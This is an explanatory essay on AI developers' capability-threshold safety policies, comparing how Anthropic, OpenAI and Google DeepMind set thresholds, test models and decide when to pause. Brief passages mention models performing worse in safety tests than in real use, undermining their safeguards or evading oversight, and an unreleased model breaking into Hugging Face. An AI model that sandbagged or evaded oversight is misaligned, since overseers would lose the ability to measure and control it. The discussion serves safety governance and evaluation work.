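# Written policies that tie AI safeguards and pauses to model capability

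## What a capability-threshold policy contains and where it came from

A capability-threshold policy is a document in which an AI developer sets out in advance which abilities would make its models dangerous, what safeguards the company must then have in place, and when it would stop training or hold back a release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies adopted their policies voluntarily.

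One row of the main table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how such a policy works. It addresses the risk of terrorism by groups without state backing, using known chemical or biological agents. A model would make such attacks more likely if it could help someone with only basic technical training produce one of these agents, beyond what that person could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities during development and before release. If a model has this one, OpenAI must protect the model against theft to a fixed standard, and must not release it to outsiders until safeguards against misuse are working.

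The next row down covers a model that could help an expert create a new agent as deadly as the worst known pathogens, or that could run the whole production process without human help. OpenAI had not yet worked out adequate safeguards for such a model, so the policy requires it to halt further development until it has. The same requirement applies to the top threshold for cyberattacks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet that threshold.

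Theft is a serious concern because a language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The developer sets the weights mainly in pretraining, a long and expensive run in which the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, people or software score the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

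A promise to "stop training" can mean different things. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A developer that holds back a release may still use the model through internal deployment, in which its own staff and systems use the model before a public release or without one. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) warned that an unreleased model can still leak, be stolen or cause harm during internal use.

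### The if-then commitment

The table row is an example of an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by someone who helped develop the idea, defines these as commitments of the form "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must ..." They also include a promise to delay deployment or development if necessary to have the mitigations ready in time.

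The primer's example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success. A developer under the commitment may offer such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the coaching, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or even keep the model. Because of the ban on keeping it, the company cannot wait until it has a dangerous model to decide what to do, so it will probably have to pause when the first warning signs appear.

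The ideal test of whether a model has crossed such a threshold would give determined amateurs the model and some basic equipment, ask them to build and release the weapon, and compare their success with that of a group working without the model. Nobody can run that test, but researchers can approximate it with harmless stand-ins for the hardest laboratory steps. In 2024 the most common tests were much simpler, such as putting biology and chemistry questions to the model. A model that does badly on easy questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but it did not have a strong argument that the risk was high either.

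### Why capability, and not a date or an amount of computing

A developer could instead have promised to pause on a certain date, or never to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Either promise would be far easier to check. Anthropic's chief executive made the case against them at the first international AI safety summit in November 2023. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) told the governments present that AI's general improvement was predictable, because it followed computing power that was growing eightfold a year, but that nobody could predict when a model would pick up a specific skill, including a dangerous one. He compared this to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of spontaneously sprouting a rocket booster. If he is right, it is a matter of luck whether a fixed date stops harmless models or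 comes too late for a dangerous one.

A computing limit tracks danger somewhat better than a calendar does, but it also becomes outdated, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same computation. Anthropic (2023) allowed for this in its first policy by counting "effective compute", roughly the computation a model would have needed without any improvement in methods. It used the figure only to schedule tests, one round for every fourfold increase. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at every doubling, and Google DeepMind's aimed for every sixfold increase. Computing thresholds remain in law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, relies on them, while its Preparedness Framework does not.

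Making the promise conditional also had a political purpose. In 2023, people worried about AI disagreed sharply with people who thought the worry premature, and a conditional promise let them agree on a policy without agreeing on a forecast. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from ARC Evals, the group of evaluators that first worked out the idea and is now called METR, made this a main selling point. If dangerous capabilities appear soon, as some expect, development halts, and if they appear late or never, developers do some testing and otherwise carry on. The October 2023 essay *RSPs are pauses done right*, an early defense of the policies, called the idea "evaluation-gated scaling" and favored it over the campaign for a general pause, which it argued lacked any coherent policy position.

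METR said its argument holds only if the tests are accurate enough. The British officials wanted thresholds so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one, but they conceded in the same document that the science of testing was unlikely to allow this for every risk. After two and a half years of practice, Anthropic concluded that its capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Capability is the right thing to tie safeguards to, since it is what causes the harm, but this choice shifted the debate from whether to act to whether a model has crossed a threshold.

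### From one company's policy to an industry habit

ARC Evals began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center and was already planning to become independent when it started advising companies on these policies. Anthropic published the first of these policies on 19 September 2023 and credited the approach to ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano. ARC Evals published its own account a week later.

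Anthropic borrowed the structure of its policy from the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, is a set of safeguards that a model needs once it has certain abilities. ASL-1 was for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker. ASL-3 would begin when a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a limited ability to act on its own. Anthropic admitted that the analogy with biology fails at the top of the scale, because laboratories can study the most dangerous pathogens but nobody had yet built an ASL-4 model. It therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any model that needed ASL-3.

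Other companies soon had a reason to follow. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the November summit, and in late October it issued a guide to what a good policy might contain. The guide listed "responsible capability scaling" first, which included thresholds, safeguards agreed in advance for each one, and preparations to pause.

OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its framework on 18 December. It graded models from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's autonomy. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or below. Google DeepMind (2024) followed on 17 May with a set of Critical Capability Levels, its term for the points at which a model could pose heightened risk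 unless the company acted. This first version was the loosest of the three. It listed graded security measures and graded deployment measures, but did not yet match either set to particular capability levels.

That same month, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish policies of this kind by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. OpenAI (2025) pointed to its Preparedness Framework when it reported its progress at the Paris summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

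METR had originally proposed that a good policy answer five questions:

- Limits: which observed abilities would make it unsafe to go on?
- Protections: which safeguards does the developer need to contain the risk?
- Evaluation: how will it catch early warning signs?
- Response: is it prepared to pause if the safeguards are not ready?
- Accountability: who makes sure that all this happens, and how can outsiders tell?

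For its survey, METR divided these policies into nine elements and looked for each in the twelve documents. All twelve companies described safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of weights. Nine set capability thresholds and nine committed to when they would test, but only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing. Without that, it is easy to miss that a model has reached a threshold. Most, but not all, of the policies included conditions for halting.

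The three companies without capability thresholds were Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Cohere's framework covers risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs, which are real problems but much less severe than a pandemic. The count of twelve therefore somewhat overstates adoption of the idea, because a company could publish a "frontier safety policy" without the if-then commitment that ARC Evals had put at the centre.

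Companies have kept revising these policies. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by May. Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026 (*The Frontier Safety Framework*). OpenAI's second version dates from April 2025. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI said it was writing a new version (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

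California's Senate Bill 53 now makes part of this practice law by requiring large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. In response, OpenAI (2026) presented a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, as the public text for legal purposes. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own practice, including the parts that go beyond what the law requires.

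### What the developers hoped to gain

Anthropic has been the most explicit about the purpose of its policy. In February 2026, it described the first purpose as an "internal forcing function". If the company cannot launch a model until certain safeguards work, the teams that build them get staff and attention they might otherwise lose to product work. Amodei had described this effect as early as 2023, when the security and misuse teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including automated filters that check what users type and what the model writes and block dangerous material. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, but the filters exist, and the policy required them before the company had a model that needed them.

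The second purpose was to get rivals to do the same, a "race to the top". Anthropic counts this as a success too, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months (three for OpenAI, eight for Google DeepMind). In its first framework, OpenAI acknowledged the companies that had published Responsible Scaling Policies. But it is hard to tell how much of the spread was due to Anthropic, because the British government was pressing every leading developer for a policy that same autumn, and the Seoul commitments brought in many of the rest.

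Anthropic's third hope was that when a model crossed a threshold, the company could show its evidence to governments and competitors and convince them of the need for common rules. METR and Amodei had presented the policies as practice for regulation, not a replacement for it. California, New York and the European Union did adopt some regulation, and Anthropic thinks the voluntary policies helped to shape it. But the thresholds themselves convinced hardly anyone. A company that is unsure whether its own model has crossed a threshold will struggle to persuade others, and by Anthropic's account the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

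A written policy can also give employees something to hold the company to. An engineer who thinks a release is reckless can point to a clause and ask whether the company has met it, instead of having only a personal judgement to set against a manager's. Anthropic anticipated this use in its first policy, which promised a procedure for reporting non-compliance, with room for anonymous feedback, by the time the company reached ASL-3.

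Employees can more easily object to a violation when the policy's wording is exact. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and when the company reviewed its compliance in October 2024, it found that the latest round had been three days late. If the policy had only promised to test "regularly," nobody would have had grounds to complain about three days. The review also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out what a model can do. Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months, reasoning that rushing made the tests worse. Anthropic (2026) still lists these lapses on its public page about the policy.

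## Choosing the dangers and wording the thresholds

To write a capability threshold, a developer starts from a harm and works backwards. To cause a pandemic deliberately, for example, someone would have to design or obtain a pathogen, check that it works, prepare it in a form that survives outside the laboratory, and release it. Most people who tried would fail at one of these steps. The developer looks for the step where a model's help would let them succeed, then describes the ability a model would need to give that help.

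Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths through which a model could lead to severe harm, and defines each Critical Capability Level (CCL) as the smallest set of abilities a model needs to do so. Each extra ability in the definition could leave a dangerous model below the threshold. If the definition required a model to both design a pathogen and order the equipment, a model that could only do the design would fall below the threshold, even though an attacker could order the equipment without its help.

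The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, follows the same steps. The harm is an event at least as bad as COVID-19, and the attacker is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The team lacks one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could take a weapon from design to release, and a model crosses the threshold when it can stand in for that specialist. In version 3.0, from February 2026, the test was only whether a model could "significantly help" groups such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Any good biology model helps such a team to some extent, so people could argue about how much help was significant. Under the new wording, they have to judge whether the model can do a particular job.

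Anthropic revised an early threshold that it had written before working out the threat. Its first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a "checkpoint" that calls for more testing. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats, and that it no longer thought the ability, at the level first described, needed ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI also moved self-replication off its main list in 2025, because it had not yet worked out well enough how the harm would happen.

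Some dangers depend on steps that a model can do little to help with. Building a nuclear weapon, for example, takes fissile material and specialized equipment, and much of the necessary knowledge is classified. OpenAI gives these reasons for concentrating on biology and chemistry, and adds that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

Outsiders have rarely been able to check this kind of reasoning. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) complained that most thresholds came from company policies that gave little explanation of how the companies chose them. Karnofsky also proposed pairing every threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run, such as having amateurs attempt a harmless stand-in for making a weapon. Such a test may be too expensive to run often, but describing it helps the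 person drafting the policy, because a threshold needs rewording if nobody can describe a result that would show a model had crossed it.

### Which dangers to include

OpenAI has published the most explicit rules for choosing dangers. It tracks an area of capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: it can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
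3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could have caused it on that scale, at that cost or with those resources using the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent or repair it.

OpenAI currently sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk, and the Critical threshold if it introduces a kind of threat with no ready precedent. High requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical requires them during development as well.

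The second criterion differs from the others because a danger can be real and still hard to measure. OpenAI puts some of these cases in a separate list of "research categories", which it studies without giving them full thresholds. They include a model's ability to carry out long plans unsupervised, to perform worse in safety tests than in real use, and to undermine the safeguards placed on it. These abilities would make every other test less trustworthy, so their place on a secondary list is uncomfortable. OpenAI does, however, require extra safeguards or more cautious testing if it finds them.

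Persuasion was one of the four areas in OpenAI's first framework, but the company dropped it in 2025, saying it did not fit its criteria. That September, Google added a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which it calls exploratory. OpenAI also covers manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote for legal compliance, but argues there that monitoring a model after release will usually work better than testing it beforehand. That argument is reasonable for influence campaigns, which unfold over weeks and leave traces, but it would be much weaker for a model that could talk a single well-placed official into something disastrous.

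The legal document also sets a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Yet OpenAI describes its upper tiers for biological weapons there in almost the same words as High and Critical. If lowering the figure from thousands of deaths to 50 leaves the thresholds where they were, the figure probably had little to do with where OpenAI put them. The figure helps decide which dangers the policy covers, and the description of the attacker and the task sets the thresholds. Anthropic gives no figure and defines catastrophic risk in general terms, with existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples.

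### The wordings compared

The table below paraphrases the thresholds in the latest versions of the three policies, including Anthropic's of July 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Known weapons: the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could be catastrophic. New weapons: it replaces the rare specialist that a well-funded team would need. | High: it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known agent. Critical: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or completes the production cycle without human help. | It gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
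| Cyberattack | No threshold. | High: it removes bottlenecks to attacks on a larger scale, for example by automating them from start to finish. Critical: it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal. | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
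| AI research | It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. | High: it is worth as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: it is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. | Acceleration: its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation: it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. |

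The companies agree that the first danger from biological weapons is an attacker with modest skills or resources who succeeds because of the model. They also compare the model's help with what people could do at some fixed point in the past. OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, with the best models of 2023. The fixed point matters because if each model were compared only with the previous one, a developer's models could go from harmless to catastrophic in a series of small steps, none of which crossed the threshold.

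The companies do not say how much help is too much. They use the words "meaningful", "significantly" and "uplift", so whoever applies the policy has to decide. Google's wording is the hardest to apply because it refers to expected harm, which depends on how many people attempt an attack and how well society defends itself. Testers cannot learn either of those from the model.

The policies differ more on cyberattacks, for which OpenAI's has two thresholds and Anthropic's has none. Anthropic may have left them out because it sets a high bar for catastrophe, and most cyberattacks fall far short of destabilizing the world. But an Anthropic employee who worries about a model's hacking ability therefore has no cyber threshold to cite.

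OpenAI's cyber thresholds also have problems. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold vague and criticized its reliance on "automating" attacks, since a model might make human hackers far more effective before it could replace them. It also called the Critical threshold extremely high. To meet that threshold, a model must be able to produce "zero-day" exploits, which are attacks through flaws unknown to the software's maker, "without human intervention". When OpenAI announced that Astra had met the threshold, it described this requirement as working "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed occasional guidance would satisfy the second description but not the first. OpenAI may only have been simplifying for a general audience, but the difference would matter in a closer case.

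### Google DeepMind's lower thresholds

In September 2025, Google DeepMind narrowed its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) to the threats it thought needed the strictest handling. This left it without a category for models that could do serious but lesser damage. In April 2026, it updated its September 2025 announcement to add one, called Tracked Capability Levels, or TCLs (Google DeepMind, 2025).

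One TCL covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It involves the same attackers and the same kind of help as the corresponding CCL, but the attacks would cause "significant but not severe harm". Google does not give a number of deaths for "significant" or "severe", so a tester cannot tell from the text alone whether a model that could help someone kill 200 people reaches the CCL, only the TCL, or neither.

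The other TCL concerns models that might act against their developer's wishes. A model reaches it when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This puts the burden of proof on Google, because the threshold can apply even if the model has not been caught escaping oversight.

A model at a TCL goes through a lighter process than one at a CCL. Google assesses the remaining risk at both levels but requires a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) only at a CCL. TCLs also differ from Google's "alert thresholds", which are set just below a CCL to show when a model may reach it before the next full assessment. Google has no TCL for cyberattacks so far.

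### The AI-research threshold

The companies include skill at AI research among the dangers because, although it does not hurt anyone directly, it could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic argues that if models speed up the development of better models, all the other threats on its list could develop very quickly. Safeguards that would have been ready in three years might then be needed in one.

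Anthropic's policy gives two ways to reach this threshold. The first is that the company's models could fully substitute for its entire set of research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. The word "entire" makes this condition demanding, because one important job that the models could not do would keep them from meeting it. Google's automation threshold refers to "any team" of its researchers, which could mean every team or just one.

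The second route is what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration". The company must observe or expect AI progress at double the normal rate, it must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration if it continues. The normal rate means both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Requiring three generations prevents one unusually good model from setting the standard. Because automated research need only be a plausible cause, managers cannot avoid the threshold by arguing that nobody has proved what caused the speed-up.

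Because progress in AI compounds, doubling its rate squares each year's gain. Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and better methods get three times as much out of each unit of it, making training 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective. At double the rate, two such years fit into one, so training becomes 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective, rather than 18.

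By the same numbers, doubling researchers' productivity is a much lower bar. Suppose that researchers who are twice as productive improve their methods twice as fast. This assumption is generous, since they may have to wait for computing time to run their experiments. Methods would then improve ninefold in a year (3 × 3), while computing power would still only triple, because better research does not by itself build more chips. The total gain would be 27-fold, equal to a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold without any extra computing power, methods would have to improve 27-fold in a year, three times their normal rate.

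Under version 3.0 of the policy, a model would cross the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could describe a doubling of either total progress or researchers' output. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed in version 3.1 that it meant total progress. It called the change minor on its website, but conceded in the policy's changelog that the new definition involved "some substantive changes".

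The choice between the two readings matters a great deal in practice. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. The staff figures came from informal polls, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, but the figures would have to be six times too high to put the model below a threshold of doubled productivity. Measured by total progress, Anthropic was close to the threshold, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning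 threshold.

By then Anthropic had revised the definition again. Suppose AI research gets harder, so that progress would have fallen to half its old speed, but AI tools bring it back to where it was. The tools have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without them, but under version 3.4 this does not count. The threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway process in which each model speeds up work on the next, and a steady trend may stay steady. That is a fair reading of the danger, but it means a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without reaching the threshold by this route.

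This was the fourth revision since Anthropic introduced an AI-research threshold in October 2024, and the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI has avoided part of the problem by using the two measures for different thresholds. Its High threshold concerns how much researchers gain from the model, while one of the two tests for Critical requires total progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. OpenAI's example is an advance like the one from o1 to o3 taking four weeks. This test sets a far higher bar than Anthropic's. On Anthropic's example figures, a year at five times the normal rate would make training about 59,000 times as effective, compared with 81 times at double the rate.

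### Capability, risk or computing power

A developer could tie its safeguards to a model's estimated risk, or to the computing power used to train it, instead of to the model's capabilities. All three approaches are in use today.

Computing power has the great advantage that a developer knows it before training starts. Nobody has to design a test or worry that the testers missed something, and a regulator can check the figure against records of chips and running time. It is a poor guide to what a model can do, for the reasons given earlier, but it is a convenient way to decide which models deserve attention, and laws use it for that purpose.

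The case for basing thresholds on risk is that risk is what people want to limit. A model with a dangerous ability that only ten vetted scientists can use may do far less harm than a slightly less able model that anyone can download for free. An estimate of risk can account for who has access to the model, how strong the safeguards are, and how many people are likely to attempt an attack.

Such an estimate is only as reliable as the guesses that go into it. Imagine that 100 groups a year try to carry out an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and that a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Expected deaths rise from 100 a year to 1,000. If an analyst assumes only ten such groups, the figures fall to 10 and 100, even though the model is the same. There are very few past attacks to base the number of groups on, and the company making the estimate usually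 wants to release the model.

Capability thresholds avoid most of these guesses, because testers can examine a model before anyone has misused it. But they give a company less guidance on what to do next. Google therefore uses them to decide which models need a fuller assessment. It treats a model that reaches none of the thresholds as an acceptable risk. If a model reaches one, Google assesses it further and may consider how widely it will release the model and what other companies' models can already do.

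Anthropic has moved further towards judging risk directly. It still lists capability thresholds, but since February 2026 it has paired them with arguments that a developer should be able to make, for example that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The company found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for models that do not exist yet. It acknowledges a drawback of this flexibility, which is that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument looks like. The change also makes it harder for employees to object, because it is much easier to show that a required safeguard is missing than that an argument is too weak.

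For now, it makes sense to use computing power to decide which models to test, capability to decide when stronger safeguards are due, and estimates of risk to decide whether those safeguards are enough. A developer that also used risk estimates to decide when stronger safeguards are due could too easily talk itself out of acting.

### A vague wording and a checkable one

Suppose that a developer wants a threshold for cyberattacks and begins with this draft:

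> The model can significantly assist serious cyberattacks on important systems.

A colleague proposes a stricter version:

> The model takes full control of isolated copies of at least three out of ten systems, each through a flaw unknown to the system's maker. Outside testers choose the systems from fully updated software used by hospitals, banks and power companies. The model has standard security tools, five attempts at each system and $10,000 of computing per attempt, and receives no human help after the first instruction. If the company has not finished the test within 30 days of the end of training, it treats the threshold as met.

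Suppose a new model takes control of four of the ten systems, but an engineer had to restart it on two of the four when it got stuck. Applying the first wording, a security researcher at the company says that taking control of four such systems is plainly significant. The manager in charge of the release answers that a good team of human hackers could have done the same, that copies in a laboratory are not important systems, and that the model has not assisted anybody. Both may be sincere, but they disagree about what "significantly", "assist" and "important" mean, and no further testing will settle that.

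Under the second wording, the restarts count as human help, so the score is two out of ten and the model is below the threshold. The researcher loses the argument but knows why, and can ask the testers to use the remaining attempts on the two disputed systems. If the model succeeds on either one without help, it has crossed the threshold, even if the manager disagrees.

The second wording leaves other disputes open. The cutoff of three out of ten is arbitrary, and a model that scores two this week might score three next week by luck. A hostile government would spend far more than $10,000. The most serious gap is the one that critics found in OpenAI's High threshold. A model that let professional hackers attack ten times as many targets, but always got stuck when working alone, would never cross the threshold. The developer could close that gap with a second test that compares how long hackers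 take with and without the model.

Precise tests also become outdated. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests chosen in advance, which the company dropped in October 2024. It explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It now relies more on judgement, which adapts better to changes in the technology but brings back arguments like the one between the researcher and the manager.

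The Critical threshold describes what a model can do, but OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A developer can write that caution into the threshold by using the broad sentence as the definition and the test as sufficient proof. A model that fails the test may then still have crossed the threshold if other evidence suggests it has.

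## Testing whether a model has reached a threshold

For most thresholds, testers have to substitute harmless tasks that would distinguish models with the dangerous ability from models without it. Testers can safely watch a model do AI research, but the threshold for it concerns a year's progress by a whole company, and they may have only a few weeks.

### Turning an ability into a test

The cheapest method is a task suite, a fixed set of problems that a computer can mark. A developer can run it on every new model, but the scores are hard to interpret. For example, a model's solving 70% of a set of programming problems doesn't show whether it could replace an engineer.

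METR's solution was to time human experts on each task, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains for general readers. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in expert working time, that it completes in 50% of its attempts. The shortest tasks in METR's first set were programming steps that take a person a few seconds, and the longest were research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours.

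In late 2025 METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The figure was only 27 minutes at an 80% success rate. A threshold that refers to "tasks that take an expert several hours" therefore needs to give a success rate too, because the choice of rate can determine whether a model reaches the threshold.

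The upper end of METR's estimate was over 20 hours, which METR blamed on a shortage of data. Long tasks are expensive to write and time, so a suite contains few of them. If a model solves five out of ten tasks of a given length, its true success rate could be from about 19% to 81%. Once a model solves nearly everything in a suite, the suite is "saturated", and the next model will get about the same score whether it is slightly better or far better.

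Trials with people test more directly whether a model could help someone cause harm. In a novice uplift trial, one group attempts a task with ordinary internet access and another group also has the model. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored about 63%. Because the groups were small, each average was uncertain by more than ten percentage points. The trial also tested only planning, and a novice with a good plan can still fail in the laboratory.

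Specialists can judge things that a marking scheme does not cover. A virologist who questions a model for a day may notice that it can identify which step usually goes wrong and explain how to fix it. But two virologists may disagree, and one's opinion of this year's model is hard to compare with another's opinion of last year's.

Developers use staff surveys mainly for the AI-research threshold, asking employees how much a model speeds up their work or whether it could do a colleague's job. Surveys cover the untidy parts of research that task suites leave out. But they depend on employees' impressions of their own productivity, and those employees work for the company that wants to release the model.

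### Bringing out what a model can do

A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers worked at elicitation, which means bringing out the most the model can do. Two basic techniques are chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-N sampling, in which the testers collect many answers to the same question and keep the best.

Best-of-N scoring, which gives a model N tries at a task and counts the best one, can change a test's result. A model that finds a working attack on 5% of its attempts will usually look harmless if it gets one try, but it has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20. Whether 20 tries is a fair test depends on the danger. A hacker knows at once which attempt broke into the system and can discard the rest, but someone following 20 different recipes for a pathogen would have to make and check each one.

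Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024 and found that some of its tests lacked these two techniques. It thought the risk of having badly underestimated a model was low, and it started tracking such gaps.

Testers also need a version of the model that does not refuse, because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model knows the answer. They need to give it the tools an attacker would have, such as a web browser or security software. Even then they will miss some capabilities, because users keep finding better ways to work with a model for months after its release. A model that deliberately did worse in tests would be even harder to measure.

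### How far a model can get between tests

Developers leave a safety buffer because models improve between tests and testers miss some capabilities. They set a warning level below the level of capability they consider dangerous, so that a model just under the warning level at one test should still be under the dangerous level at the next.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for testing models at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods), and at least every three months. The tests were meant to give a warning when a model had a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would appear.

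Anthropic's own example of a normal year, in which training becomes nine times as effective, can show how well this would have worked. Doubling the pace of progress makes that 81 times. A model that falls just short of the alarm could then have the following successors by the next test:

| Pace of progress | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (9 times a year) | 1.7 times | 3 times |
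| Doubled (81 times a year) | 3 times | 9 times |

At the normal pace, the buffer lasts nearly ten months, so a model tested after six months would be at half the dangerous level (3 ÷ 6). At double the pace, the buffer lasts less than five months, and a model tested after six would already be 50% above the dangerous level (9 ÷ 6). By these numbers, Anthropic's move from testing every three months to every six in October 2024 was safe enough if progress stayed at the normal pace, but it removed the margin that would have protected the company if the pace doubled.

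The rule about fourfold increases works however fast effective compute grows, provided that someone tracks it. The rule left a 1.5-fold margin (6 ÷ 4) for everything else, including poor elicitation. If the testers' methods made a model look as if it had half its actual effective compute, the error exceeded that margin.

This approach requires testers to recognize a model with a sixth of the dangerous amount of effective compute, which Anthropic found it could not do. It had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, and it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. It used observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic considered this a minimal risk while abilities improved smoothly as models grew, but warned that it might need proper predictions later.

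### Acting when nobody can rule the danger out

A single success shows that a model has an ability, but repeated failures are weaker evidence that it lacks one. If a model fails 50 separate attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be nearly 6%, and at that rate an attacker who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Testers usually rule out a dangerous ability by showing that the model fails at something easier. They can no longer do this once the model passes the easier tests, which often happens well before anyone has shown that it can do the dangerous thing. The company then doesn't know whether its model has crossed the threshold, so its policy needs a default for such cases.

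In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without having concluded that the model needed them. It could not rule out that Opus 4 needed them, though it had been able to do so for every earlier model and for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day.

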